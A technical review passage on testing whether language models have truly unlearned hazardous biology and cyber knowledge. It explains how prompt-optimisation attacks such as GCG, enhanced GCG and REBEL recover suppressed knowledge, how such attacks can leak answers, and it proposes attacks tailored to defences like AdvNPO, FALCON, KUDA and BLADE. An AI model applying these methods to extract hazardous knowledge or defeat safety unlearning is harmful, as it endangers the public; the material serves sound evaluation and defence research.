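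To supply the knowledge, the search would also need access to the answers. Łucki and colleagues fitted each prefix to six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Getting all six right adds only half a percentage point to accuracy on 1,273 questions. Testing several prefixes on the full benchmark and reporting the best one adds a little more information about the answers, but a choice among $N$ prefixes can convey at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is less than 5 bits for the 24 prefixes they analysed. The search therefore could not have learned the other 1,267 answers one by one.

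A prefix fitted to six questions could still make the model follow a rule that works on the others, and several such rules work on WMDP's biology questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of them, and that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time. Gemma 2B answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of these, it still chose the correct option in every order when the question text was removed.

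A prefix that made the RMU model choose the longest option would raise its accuracy from 29.9% to about 42%, even if the model used no knowledge of biology. That would be half the gain that Łucki and colleagues reported. But choosing the longest option can't explain the full 53.9% accuracy they reported, let alone the 62.5% that enhanced GCG reached on the Llama model unlearned with OrthoGrad.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* offers some evidence on how much models gain from seeing the benchmark's style. With solved WMDP questions placed before each new one, the original Llama 3 8B improved only from 69.1% to 70.9%, and the original Zephyr fell from 65.9% to 65.0%. The examples evidently taught these two models no useful rule that they weren't already applying. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an optimised prefix might push a model towards such a rule more strongly than examples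 do.

Researchers met the same problem in earlier work on which facts a language model knows. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) found that the facts used to fit a prompt share regularities with the facts used to test it, and that every prompt-search method they examined exploited them. For example, if half the novelists in a benchmark come from Osterfell, a prompt fitted to a few of them can learn to produce "Osterfell" for all of them. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, notes that optimised prompts have produced correct answers even from models with random weights, which know nothing, so the answers must have come from the prompt.

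### A prefix that helped a model with nothing unlearned

Feng and colleagues tested their argument on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that had not gone through unlearning. They trained a copy of it on the WMDP biology test questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven of the questions to optimise an enhanced GCG prefix on that copy. When they tested the original model with the prefix before every question, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

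Feng and colleagues conclude that optimising a prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set. The overfitted copy contained the answers, but the search used only the copy's behaviour on seven questions. The rise amounts to about 177 additional correct answers, of which those seven questions can account for at most seven. It is hard to see how the prefix could have supplied the rest.

The prefix may instead have made a small model better at multiple-choice tests. It could have pushed the model towards longer options, or made it compare the options more carefully and so use biology it already knew. The model scored 39.9% with one prompt, and it may have known more than that score reflects.

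In another experiment, they fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose significantly. The model can't have known anything about those people, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A prefix fitted to seven questions has far less to learn from, but it could benefit from the same kind of pattern.

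A few additional runs would help separate injected answers from better test-taking:

- Optimise a prefix on the ordinary model with the same seven questions. If it works equally well, the overfitted copy was unnecessary.
- Overfit a copy to a shuffled answer key and optimise a prefix on that. If this prefix also raises accuracy on the real key, the benchmark's answers can't be the cause.
- Remove the question and leave only the prefix and the options. If the prefix still helps, part of the gain probably comes from shortcuts.

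The last result would need careful interpretation. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options and answer it from real knowledge.

Feng and colleagues report none of these runs, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply to their experiment. Still, their result weakens the usual inference from attack scores, because a prefix added 14 points to the score of a model that had not undergone unlearning. A similar rise in an unlearned model therefore need not mean that the attack reversed any of the unlearning.

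This matters most for NPO, whose score rose by only 16.5 points in Łucki and colleagues' test. They don't report how their prefixes affected the original Zephyr, so it's unclear how much of the gain was unrelated to unlearning. Their fine-tuning test on NPO isn't fully independent evidence either, because they wrote its training examples as multiple-choice questions, which may also have made the model better at taking multiple-choice tests.

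The case against RMU is much stronger, because the model's accuracy also returned when Łucki and colleagues edited its activations or fine-tuned it on a few unrelated texts. Neither test added anything to the prompt, and the fine-tuning used plain text rather than multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing a letter and producing an answer

How a tester scores the model's answer can change the result as much as the attack does. Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy for enhanced GCG on WMDP biology when they scored the most probable answer letter, but 26.3% when they scored the text of the answer.

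The prefix may mainly help the model choose among options. If so, the letter score exaggerates what an attacker could learn, because someone who needs hazardous information doesn't start with four possible answers, one of them correct. Alternatively, the knowledge may still be in the weights, with RMU's remaining noise keeping the model from writing it out. In that case, unlearning would have failed, although this prefix would be of limited use to an attacker.

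The better reading depends on how Feng and colleagues obtained the 26.3%, which they describe in two ways. In their discussion, they refer to checking text the model wrote freely. A model with no knowledge would rarely write the right answer to a specialised question, so 26.3% would then be a substantial recovery. But in a figure caption they refer to "maximum text generation", which resembles their rule of comparing the probabilities of the four answers written out in full. Guessing scores 25% under that rule, so 26.3% would be no evidence of knowledge. They describe the improvement as small, which fits the second procedure better.

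The text rule can also underestimate knowledge. It gives the model the question without the options, and some WMDP questions make little sense without them. Even a model that knows the subject well has no reason to answer "All of the above" if it hasn't seen the options. The ceiling for a text score should therefore be the original model's text score, which could be far below the 64% it scored when answering by letter.

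Fine-tuning attacks produced a similar split, bringing letter accuracy back to about the original model's level but restoring less of the text accuracy, particularly for NPO. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage in several formats, since a fact that leaks in any of them hasn't been removed.

### Adversarial compression

A tester can limit injection by requiring the prompt to be shorter than the answer. The adversarial compression ratio (ACR), which Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a measure of memorisation, does this by comparing the two lengths. For a model $M$ and a text $y$,

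$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce exactly $y$ when it always picks the most probable next token. The bars count tokens. If the ratio is above 1, the model has produced more text than it received.

Suppose the sentence "Maren Tollefsby was born in the fishing town of Osterfell" has 15 tokens. A search for the shortest prompt gives these results.

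| Model | Shortest prompt | ACR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 tokens | 3.0 |
| Unlearned | 6 tokens | 2.5 |
| Retain-only | 20 tokens | 0.75 |

If the unlearned model needed a prompt only slightly longer than the original model did to produce the sentence, while the retain-only model needed a prompt longer than the sentence itself, this would be good evidence that the sentence survived unlearning.

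The ratio is less reliable when the wording is ordinary and only one detail is hard to guess. A six-token prompt might contain both "Tollefsby" and "Osterfell", leaving the model to add only the familiar words between them. A model never trained on information about her could also score 2.5, so the tester still needs the retain-only row. The ratio can also miss retained knowledge when answers are very short. The letter of a multiple-choice answer is a single token, so its ratio can't exceed 1 even if the model retains the knowledge needed to choose it.

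Feng and colleagues adapted the idea to WMDP by keeping the question and searching for the shortest suffix that led to the right answer. They counted an attack as successful if the suffix was shorter than a limit they set separately for each task. They tested the original Zephyr and its RMU and NPO versions on 100 questions from each of the three subjects.

| Task | What the model must do | Success compared with the original model |
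|---|---|---|
| Choose | Prefer the right letter among the four | Slightly lower for RMU and NPO |
| Option | Prefer the right answer over every other token in the vocabulary | Much lower for both |
| Generate | Write the text of the right answer | RMU lower on biology and cybersecurity, NPO usually higher |

NPO's training lowers the probability of hazardous answers, so it is unlikely to have increased the model's hazardous knowledge, even though the results of the last task suggest it did. The NPO model may instead be easier to steer with a suffix, in which case the attack's success partly measures how controllable the model is. RMU and NPO look similar on the first two tasks and very different on the third, so a tester who ran only one task could reach the wrong conclusion about either method.

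Feng and colleagues recommend compression as a demanding test that is informative mainly when the model fails it. If a short prompt still brings out a long memorised passage, unlearning has failed. If no short prompt does, the model may still be able to state the facts in other words.

### Hints from the attacking model

Readable attack prompts can give away the answer too, especially when another language model writes them. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* originally included an attack called PAIR, in which one model writes a prompt, a judge scores the reply, and the first model revises its prompt. The team dropped PAIR from WMDP++ because its prompts kept leaking information.

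Some prompts stated the answer outright in an introduction to the question. The team fixed this by having the judge check whether the reply merely repeated a fact from the prompt. Indirect clues were harder to deal with. In one published example, the introduction describes a biological process in general terms, and the question then asks for the name of that kind of process.

The same thing could happen with Maren Tollefsby. Suppose the options for her birthplace are a port and three mountain villages, and the prompt begins by mentioning that she learned to sail outside her parents' front door. A filter for the word "Osterfell" would miss this hint, but a model that had never heard of her could use it to choose the port. Giving the same prompt to a retain-only model would expose the problem.

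On TOFU, Rybak and colleagues instruct REBEL's attacking model not to reveal the answer, but on WMDP they encourage it to give hints. When the unlearned model is undecided, they tell the attacking model to add keywords unique to the correct answer. When the unlearned model strongly prefers a wrong option, they ask for a scenario that makes that option impossible. A model could use such clues to work out the answer by ordinary reasoning, without recalling any of the forgotten material.

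Some of the published rewrites also change the question. One changes whether a technique could be used for a certain purpose to whether it would work "definitively and without exception". Another replaces a question about which option has the worst effect with one about a different, specific effect. The scoring still uses the answer to the original question, so a model choosing that answer after such a change isn't clear evidence that it recovered the knowledge.

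### A separate search for every answer

REBEL's highest published success rate is 93%, on WMDP. Rybak and colleagues attacked several versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 100 of WMDP's biology questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the right option became the most probable.

| Method | Plain question | Up to 1,000 tries without refinement | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 32 | 66 | 93 |
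| UNDIAL (trains towards the model's own adjusted predictions) | 26 | 51 | 85 |
| IdkDPO | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| NPO | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 21 | 24 | 31 |

The attack runs a separate search for each question, trying up to 4,220 prompts and stopping when the model ranks the correct option first. Using the answer key to pick one of 4,220 prompts can convey up to $\log_2 4220\approx 12$ bits, six times the 2 bits in a four-option answer. The search could therefore supply every answer through selection alone, even if no prompt contained a hint. By contrast, Łucki and colleagues' search used 12 bits of answers for the entire benchmark.

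In the extreme case, a model that knows nothing and chooses at random each time the wording changes has a $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94%, chance of picking the right option at least once in ten prompts. Real models are less erratic. The GradDiff version reached only 31%, so it must have kept the same option through most rewordings or moved between wrong ones. A low score under this search is therefore fairly informative, but a high score could come from surviving knowledge, hints or unstable choices.

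The 93% is also probably higher than the model's original knowledge can explain. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* measured 69.1% accuracy for Llama 3 8B before unlearning, and unlearning is very unlikely to have added biology knowledge. If the IdkNLL version retained enough knowledge to answer 69 of the 100 questions, the search must have found the right letter on 24 of the other 31. The score would also be 93% if the model retained enough knowledge to answer 40 questions and the search found the right letter on 53 of the other 60.

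This comparison is only a rough check. The 69.1% comes from the full set of 1,273 questions, and the 100 that Rybak and colleagues used may have been easier. The two studies may also have used different prompts or versions of Llama 3 8B. More importantly, the 69.1% comes from one attempt per question. The original model would almost certainly score higher if it also got up to 4,220 prompts, partly because some wordings would help it use what it knows. The extra 24 points are still a good reason not to read the 93% as the share of answers the model still knew, but they don't measure how much information the prompts injected.

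Running REBEL on the original model would provide the missing upper baseline. For a lower baseline, the tester could repeat the search on the unlearned model, targeting a randomly chosen wrong option for each question. If the search could get the model to choose those wrong options on 90% of the questions, its 93% success with the right ones would be very weak evidence that the knowledge survived.

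### A checklist of controls

- **Held-out questions.** Fit the attack to some questions and score it on others. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) applies the same principle to fine-tuning attacks by requiring that the new training data contain no direct information about the test questions. On WMDP biology, it also helps to use the 868 questions that remained after *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed those that models could answer through shortcuts.
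- **A retain-only model.** Run the same attack, with the same number of tries, on a model that never saw the forget set. Yang and Yeung build theirs by repeating the original training sequence with only the forgotten facts left out. Going back to a checkpoint from before that training is a poor substitute because it loses the retained facts too. In their tests, the earlier checkpoint had a loss of 6.6 on those facts, compared with 2.4 for the retain-only model. The comparison also catches answers that are easy to guess, such as the gender of an invented author, which Gupta and colleagues' audit counted as a clear leak.
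- **Several answer formats.** Report letter probabilities and freely written answers, and score the original model in the same formats.
- **A stated injection budget.** Before the test, set limits on the length of the prompt, the number of prompts per question and the number of answers the attacker may see. Feng and colleagues propose such a budget but acknowledge that counting bits is only a rough measure. A rule like "choose the longest option" takes very few bits and is right on 42% of the biology questions, so a small budget doesn't replace the other controls.

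## Training the unlearned model to resist attack prompts

Most unlearning methods train on plain questions or texts from the forget set, and attack prompts exploit wordings that this training doesn't cover. A developer can try to prevent this by also training the model against attacks. Searching for a new attack prompt at every training step would take far too long, so these methods disturb the model's activations or weights instead. Other methods change the unlearning loss to try to make the forgetting more resistant to attack.

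### Latent adversarial unlearning

After recovering facts from NPO models with GCG suffixes, Yuan and colleagues proposed a defence called latent adversarial unlearning. A prompt can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations. The developer therefore looks for a change in the activations that brings back the forgotten answer, then trains the model to withhold the answer even with that change in place. In simplified notation, the objective is

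$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\kappa}-\log\pi_\theta\big(y\,|\,h_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\right].$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation that question $x$ produces at a chosen layer, $\delta$ is a perturbation added to it, and $\kappa$ limits the perturbation's length. The quantity after the minus sign is the log-probability of the forgotten answer $y$. The inner minimisation plays the attacker and makes the answer likely, while the outer maximisation makes it unlikely again. Each training step works as follows:

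1. The program runs a batch of forget-set questions through the early layers, up to layer 4 in the main experiments.
2. With the weights fixed, it adjusts $\delta$ for six gradient steps to make the forgotten answers more likely.
3. With $\delta$ fixed, it updates the weights to make those answers unlikely despite the perturbation. A retain loss can be added at this point.

Suppose the later layers turn a two-number activation $h$ into a score $w\cdot h$, and the probability of "Osterfell" is $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot h})$. With $h=(1,2)$ and $w=(2,-3)$, the score is −4 and the probability is 0.018, so the fact looks forgotten. A perturbation of length 1 raises the score most when it points along $w$. The increase is then the length of $w$, about 3.6, which brings the score to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40. The outer step can lower the unperturbed score to −7.6, so that the same perturbation raises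 it only to −4. It can also shorten $w$, which makes the later layers less sensitive to any perturbation.

Attacking the model's activations takes much less computation than searching for prompts, because gradient descent can adjust the activations directly, without trying out token swaps as GCG does. Training against suffixes would also mean repeating the GCG search as the model's weights change.

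The drawback is that perturbations only approximate the effects of prompts. Some may match no text that anyone could type, and the model may lose useful knowledge by learning to resist them, for no benefit. The training also doesn't cover prompts that may move the activations further than $\kappa$ allows.

Yuan and colleagues applied the idea to gradient ascent and NPO, producing AdvGA and AdvNPO. AdvNPO's loss is

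$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AdvNPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\,|\,h_\theta(x)+\delta^*)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\,|\,x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation found in the inner step. Ordinary NPO stops pushing once the answer is improbable after the plain question. If the original model gave "Osterfell" a probability of 0.8 and $\beta=1$, NPO's weight in the example above would be only 0.04, but AdvNPO's would be 0.67. AdvNPO therefore keeps training until the perturbation no longer brings the answer back.

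### What AdvGA and AdvNPO gained

Yuan and colleagues report that their methods improve unlearning by over 53.5% and reduce neighbouring knowledge by less than 11.6%. Neighbouring knowledge means facts closely related to the forgotten person that the model should keep. The main tests used RWKU, with results averaged over ten people. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Plain questions | Attack prompts | Neighbouring knowledge |
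|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.6 | 68.5 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 48.2 | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 39.0 | 35.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 14.7 | 12.0 | 63.3 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 40.6 | 43.2 | 77.6 |
| AdvNPO with a retain loss | 18.9 | 16.0 | 69.4 |

The headline figures roughly match AdvNPO's average, but not AdvGA's. Across two Llama models and three choices of retain loss, AdvNPO cut the remaining forget-set score by 50% to 61.5% compared with NPO. AdvGA cut it by 9% to 42% compared with gradient ascent. The 42% cut came from a Llama 3.1 model trained without a retain loss, whose score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 72.0 before unlearning to 24.3. Its score on a general test of factual knowledge also fell by more than half, so its lower attack score partly reflects general damage.

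The figure for neighbouring knowledge compares each method with ordinary unlearning, which had already reduced that knowledge somewhat. The three AdvNPO versions scored 20% to 28% lower on neighbouring knowledge than the original Llama 3.

AdvNPO scores low under attack, but RWKU's attack prompts also recovered little from models unlearned with ordinary NPO. Under attack, both NPO versions in the table scored within four points of their plain-question results, so the improvement comes mostly from stronger forgetting overall and is weak evidence of resistance to attack in particular. Gradient ascent is a better test because attack prompts do recover knowledge from models unlearned with it. On Llama 3, the gap between attack prompts and plain questions grew from 4 points with gradient ascent to 12 with AdvGA.

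A stronger run of ordinary NPO might have produced similar results. With the retain loss in the table, NPO lost 10.0 points of neighbouring knowledge for 31.5 points of forgetting, and AdvNPO lost 18.2 for 57.4. Both lost about one point of neighbouring knowledge for every three points of forgetting. On Llama 3.1, AdvNPO lost more neighbouring knowledge per point of forgetting than NPO did. However, the last points of forgetting may damage neighbouring knowledge more than the first, so the methods should be compared at the same level of forgetting.

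The test with GCG suffixes is better evidence of resistance. Yuan and colleagues optimised suffixes on ten AdvNPO models, using the test questions, and also tried suffixes optimised on the original model. Scores under attack rose nearly twice as much for ordinary NPO as for AdvNPO, and suffixes from the original model, which had worked well on ordinary NPO, had little effect on AdvNPO. The attack was partly adapted to the defence, since one version used the defended model's own gradients, but the search method was unchanged and did not target the way AdvNPO had been trained.

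The choice of perturbation also affects forgetting in ways the theory doesn't fully explain. Even a small random perturbation, with no inner steps, improved forgetting, so some of the benefit may come from noise. Too many inner steps made forgetting worse. Perturbing an early layer worked better than perturbing a late one, but perturbing the input embeddings didn't work. It is therefore unclear whether AdvNPO resists the embedding attacks of Schwinn and colleagues, which act on those embeddings.

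A low knowledge score does not prove that a model has lost all trace of the forgotten text. On news articles from the MUSE benchmark, AdvNPO without a retain loss reduced a Llama 2 model's knowledge score from 63.9 to 6.1 on the forgotten articles, but also from 55.2 to 7.3 on the retained ones. Even this badly damaged model's token probabilities showed that it had trained on the forgotten articles. On a membership test, which uses those probabilities to judge whether a text was in the training data, it scored −95.5. The original model scored −99.8, and a model trained only on the retained data would score 0.

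### FALCON's contrastive change to the activations

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, don't train against attacks. They try to move the activations on hazardous text so far from their original state that an attack can't easily restore them. FALCON changes a single layer, chosen because the activations of forget-set and retain-set texts have the least in common there. Its forget loss for one text is

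$$\mathcal{L}_F=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}}.$$

Here $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between the text's current activation and a target direction, each $s_j^-$ is its similarity to an activation from the original model, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.7. The loss is called contrastive because it falls as the activation becomes more similar to the target and less similar to the original activations. With a single comparison activation, the loss is 1.64 if the text's activation is unchanged from the original model ($s^+=0$, $s^-=1$), and 0.28 once it has moved most of the way to the target ($s^+=0.9$, $s^-=0.1$).

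RMU pushes activations towards a random direction. FALCON also starts from a random vector, but reduces its overlap with the directions that dominate the model's activations. When a forgetting update would increase the retain loss, FALCON removes the conflicting part. For example, if the forgetting gradient is (3, −1) and the retaining gradient is (0, 2), the forgetting gradient becomes (3, 0). The contrastive loss causes most of the forgetting. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with a squared distance, the WMDP score of their test model, Yi-6B-Chat, rose from 27.5% to 50.7%.

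FALCON lowered this model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 65.4% to 27.7%. Hu and colleagues then attacked the unlearned model with enhanced GCG, the prefix search designed for unlearned models.

| Search steps | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain format | 27.6% | 28.4% | 27.9% | 28.9% |
| Chat format | 26.7% | 25.9% | 27.6% | 27.6% |

The best result recovered only 3% of the lost accuracy, which could be chance. Enhanced GCG is a more relevant test than plain GCG because it is designed to restore the original model's activations. But it was built for other methods, and Hu and colleagues didn't aim it at the one layer that FALCON changes. They also report no attack on an RMU version of Yi-6B-Chat, which would have shown whether their search could succeed on this model at all. This matters because enhanced GCG can miss knowledge that a better search would recover, as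 it did in one of the two studies of Zephyr's RMU version.

Hu and colleagues changed the training for their resistance experiments, updating the model on each forget-set text separately. It's therefore unclear whether their results on general ability came from the model that withstood the attack.

In those results, FALCON suppressed a good deal of safe knowledge in subjects close to the forgotten ones, along with the hazardous knowledge. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 61.9% to 60.3%, but accuracy in computer security fell from 72% to 23%, which is no better than guessing. Virology fell from 47% to 31%, high-school biology from 78% to 68% and professional medicine from 67% to 58%.

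### Training against small changes to the weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation disturbs the weights instead of the activations. As *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) explains, it steers training towards weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, by optimising against the worst small change. For unlearning, the objective can take the form

$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta+\epsilon)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)\right],$$

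where $\epsilon$ is a change to the weights, $\rho$ limits its size and $\lambda$ balances forgetting against retention. The main purpose is to stop a little fine-tuning from bringing the knowledge back.

It could also help against prompts, because a change in activations can have the same effect as a change in weights. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and an attack prompt shifts the activation by $\delta$. The layer's output then changes by $W\delta$. Changing the weights by

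$$E=\frac{W\delta h^{\top}}{\|h\|^2}$$

would have produced the same output, since $Eh=W\delta$. A model that withholds the answer under every small weight change therefore also withholds it under some shifts in activation. This holds exactly for only one token at one layer, and a prompt affects many tokens at once, so the argument is a reason to expect some protection but doesn't guarantee it.

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that sharpness-aware unlearning improved resistance to jailbreak prompts as well as to fine-tuning. To judge how far this resistance extends, a tester would need to optimise the prompts on the resulting model, because prompts prepared on another model may fail to transfer. The tester should also check whether the model retains safe knowledge close to the forget set, since a model that is less sensitive to hazardous questions may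 also become less sensitive to related harmless ones.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) covers related work by Rezkellah and Dakhmouche, who constrain a model's weights to get both unlearning and resistance to jailbreaks. Against a gradient-based jailbreak, a method called PCR kept refusal rates at 100% on Llama 3.1 8B and 97.4% on Gemma 2B, but only 26.7% on Mistral 7B. A defence that leaves the weights unchanged did better on Mistral, at 37.5%. Because the results vary so much between models, they may not hold for a new one. They also measure how often a model refuses, not whether it has forgotten the facts.

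A weak attack can make it impossible to tell whether adversarial training helps. For example, Jang and colleagues' reworded prompts recovered so little of the removed knowledge from the plain RMU model that the adversarially trained version had almost nothing to prevent.

### KUDA and BLADE

Two methods from 2026 combine good results on the usual benchmarks with a test under attack prompts. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, first look for the layers that store facts. They corrupt a question so that the model gets it wrong, restore one component's activations at a time, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. They then train four neighbouring layers, changing only their feed-forward networks, the parts that seem to hold most factual associations. The forget loss is

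$$\mathcal{L}_f=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta(1-\cos(h_\theta(x),h_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)))\big)\right],$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ and $h_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)$ are the activations of the model in training and the original model, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. It falls as the two activations point in more different directions. RMU pulls activations towards a chosen point, but KUDA only pushes them away from where they were. Before each update, KUDA also removes the directions that retain-set text uses most, which limits the damage to other knowledge.

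KUDA's advantage over RMU depends on the model. On Zephyr-7B, the two methods had similar MMLU scores and similar accuracy on WMDP biology, at 29.9% for KUDA and 29.2% for RMU. On the newer Qwen3 8B, KUDA lowered biology accuracy from 74.2% to 28.4%, while RMU lowered it only to 36.5%. KUDA also kept an MMLU score of 68.9%, compared with 60.0% for RMU and 73.0% for the original model.

For the prompt test, Fang and colleagues used FocusOnKey, which adds a short instruction to focus on the most important words in the question. They ran it on models that had unlearned either the Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles. The accuracy of models unlearned with RMU rose above that of the retain-only model, while the accuracy of those unlearned with KUDA stayed below it, especially on the news articles.

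The attack wasn't adapted to KUDA. FocusOnKey is based on the idea that unlearning mostly disrupts a model's attention to key words, but KUDA changes the feed-forward networks and leaves the attention weights unchanged, so an instruction meant to restore attention may have little effect. A prefix optimised with gradients, like the one that worked on RMU, would be a much harder test.

The news result has another weakness. Without any attack, KUDA scored 0.26 on questions about the forgotten articles, compared with 33.3 for the retain-only model, which could get some answers partly right from general knowledge. A model that had merely lost the articles should do about as well as one that never read them, but Fang and colleagues treat any score below the retain-only model's as completed forgetting. KUDA's near-zero score suggests that it no longer responds normally to these questions. If so,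 its low score under attack isn't surprising. The result on the novels is more convincing because KUDA scored 26.7, close to the retain-only model's 28.9.

Most neighbouring knowledge survived in these two tests. The score on retained material from a Harry Potter fan wiki fell from 67.0 to 62.0, and the score on retained news fell from 55.0 to 53.1. The evidence is weaker for hazardous science. When Fang and colleagues used safe texts on related subjects as the retain set, KUDA scored 54.5% on MMLU, compared with 51.9% for RMU. However, they give only the overall score, and the collapse in computer security was not visible in FALCON's overall score.

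Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train the model to be unsure of each token in the forget set. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p_t)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $H(p_t)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction at token $t$. They set $\tau$ to 0.7. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the model reaches this threshold when it is as unsure as if it were choosing among about 3,800 equally likely tokens. The loss for that token is then exactly zero, so training stops pushing on it. Three steps of ordinary training on the retain set come before each forgetting step, to repair damage from the previous one.

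Toufikuzzaman and colleagues attacked one-billion-parameter Llama models that had unlearned TOFU authors. They optimised a 20-token GCG suffix against each unlearned model for 200 steps, with the forgotten answer as the target. On the 1% split, the attack succeeded least often against BLADE. On the larger splits, it succeeded about as often against BLADE as against PDU, an earlier method that also limits damage to the retain set, and more often against the other methods. Two fixed prompts, a prefix injection and an affirmative suffix, also succeeded least often against BLADE on every split.

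This GCG attack was better adapted to the defended model than KUDA's prompt test, since its search used that model's gradients. But it covered only 25 questions per model, so even if it failed on all of them, the true success rate could be as high as 11%. It also used only suffixes, which can miss knowledge that a prefix would recover.

On TOFU's 10% split, BLADE's replies also overlapped far less with the forgotten answers than a retain-only model's did (0.04 compared with 0.38). Its utility was almost identical to the retain-only model's, so it kept what it should know about other authors and the real world. However, facts about one invented author are fairly easy to separate from facts about another. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested BLADE on a whole field such as unsafe biology, where safe and hazardous knowledge overlap more.

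The available tests can't show whether BLADE or KUDA is stronger, because no prompt attack was tried on both. BLADE was tested against the harder attack, while KUDA was tested on hazardous knowledge, but those tests didn't include a prompt attack.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester redesigns after learning how a defence works. Such attacks can succeed where standard ones fail. For example, RMU withstood plain GCG but not the version that Łucki and colleagues designed to exploit its weaknesses. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* uses enhanced GCG for this reason. It also attacks the activations directly, measuring how unlearning shifted them in each model before trying to reverse the shift.

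Testers can often work out how to attack a defence from its training loss, because the loss specifies what the developer changed. The last column below lists attacks that would be reasonable to test next.

| Defence | Prompt attack tried | An attack aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|
| AdvNPO | GCG suffixes | A prefix that shifts the activations further than the training allowed |
| FALCON | Enhanced GCG | A prefix that moves the changed layer's activations away from FALCON's target direction |
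| KUDA | FocusOnKey | A prefix that makes the activations point the same way as the original model's |
| BLADE | GCG suffixes and two fixed prompts | A prefix that makes the model's predictions match the original model's |

Even a well-designed attack gives limited evidence when it fails. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has lost a fact or is merely suppressing it. If an attack works on 70% of models that suppress facts and never on models that have lost them, a failed attack raises the probability that the fact is gone from 50% to 77%. If the developer has trained the model against this attack, so that the attack works on only 10% of models that suppress facts, a failure raises the probability only to 53%. The failure is less informative because the training makes the attack likely to fail even when the knowledge remains.

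BLADE clearly shows that a method can score well without removing knowledge. It freezes every original weight and stores the whole effect of unlearning in small adapters added to the network. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count as an advantage. A developer can make the unlearning harder to undo by merging the adapters into the weights before release, but the model's replies to prompts would be essentially the same. More generally, changing the weights or activations of models that pass prompt tests has often recovered the knowledge, and *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps.

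## Input filters, separable storage and leaving the data out

Adversarial training tries to fix weights that already hold the unwanted knowledge. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and intercept questions about that knowledge, build the model with the knowledge in parts that can be switched off, or keep the material out of the training data.

### Corrupting the question before the model reads it

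*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places a small classifier in front of an unchanged model. The classifier estimates how likely it is that a prompt concerns the forgotten subject. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the program distorts the prompt's embeddings, and the model answers the distorted prompt. Other prompts go through unaltered, so answers on other subjects get worse only when the classifier flags a prompt by mistake.

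The program changes just the first number in each token's embedding. The developer sets the strength of the change, $\sigma$, so that the model scores about as well on forget-set questions as a model that never learned the answers. There is usually no such model to measure, so the developer uses an estimate, such as 25% on four-option questions. If $d(\sigma)$ is the gap between the model's score and that estimate, each step of the search is

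$$\sigma_{\text{new}}=\sigma-\eta\,\frac{d(\sigma+\mu)-d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is a small test change and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose $\sigma=10$ and $\mu=\eta=1$. The model scores 45% at strength 11 and 49% at strength 9, so the gaps are 20 and 24 points. The fraction is −2, and the strength rises to 12. The search needs only the model's outputs, which makes it practical for very large models. Liu and colleagues applied the method to 100 models, the largest with 236 billion parameters.

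Liu and colleagues decided against having the program refuse whenever the classifier flags a prompt, because a model that had never seen the forgotten data would be unlikely to give a stock refusal. Refusals would also help attacks like Targeted Active Search, which looks for them.

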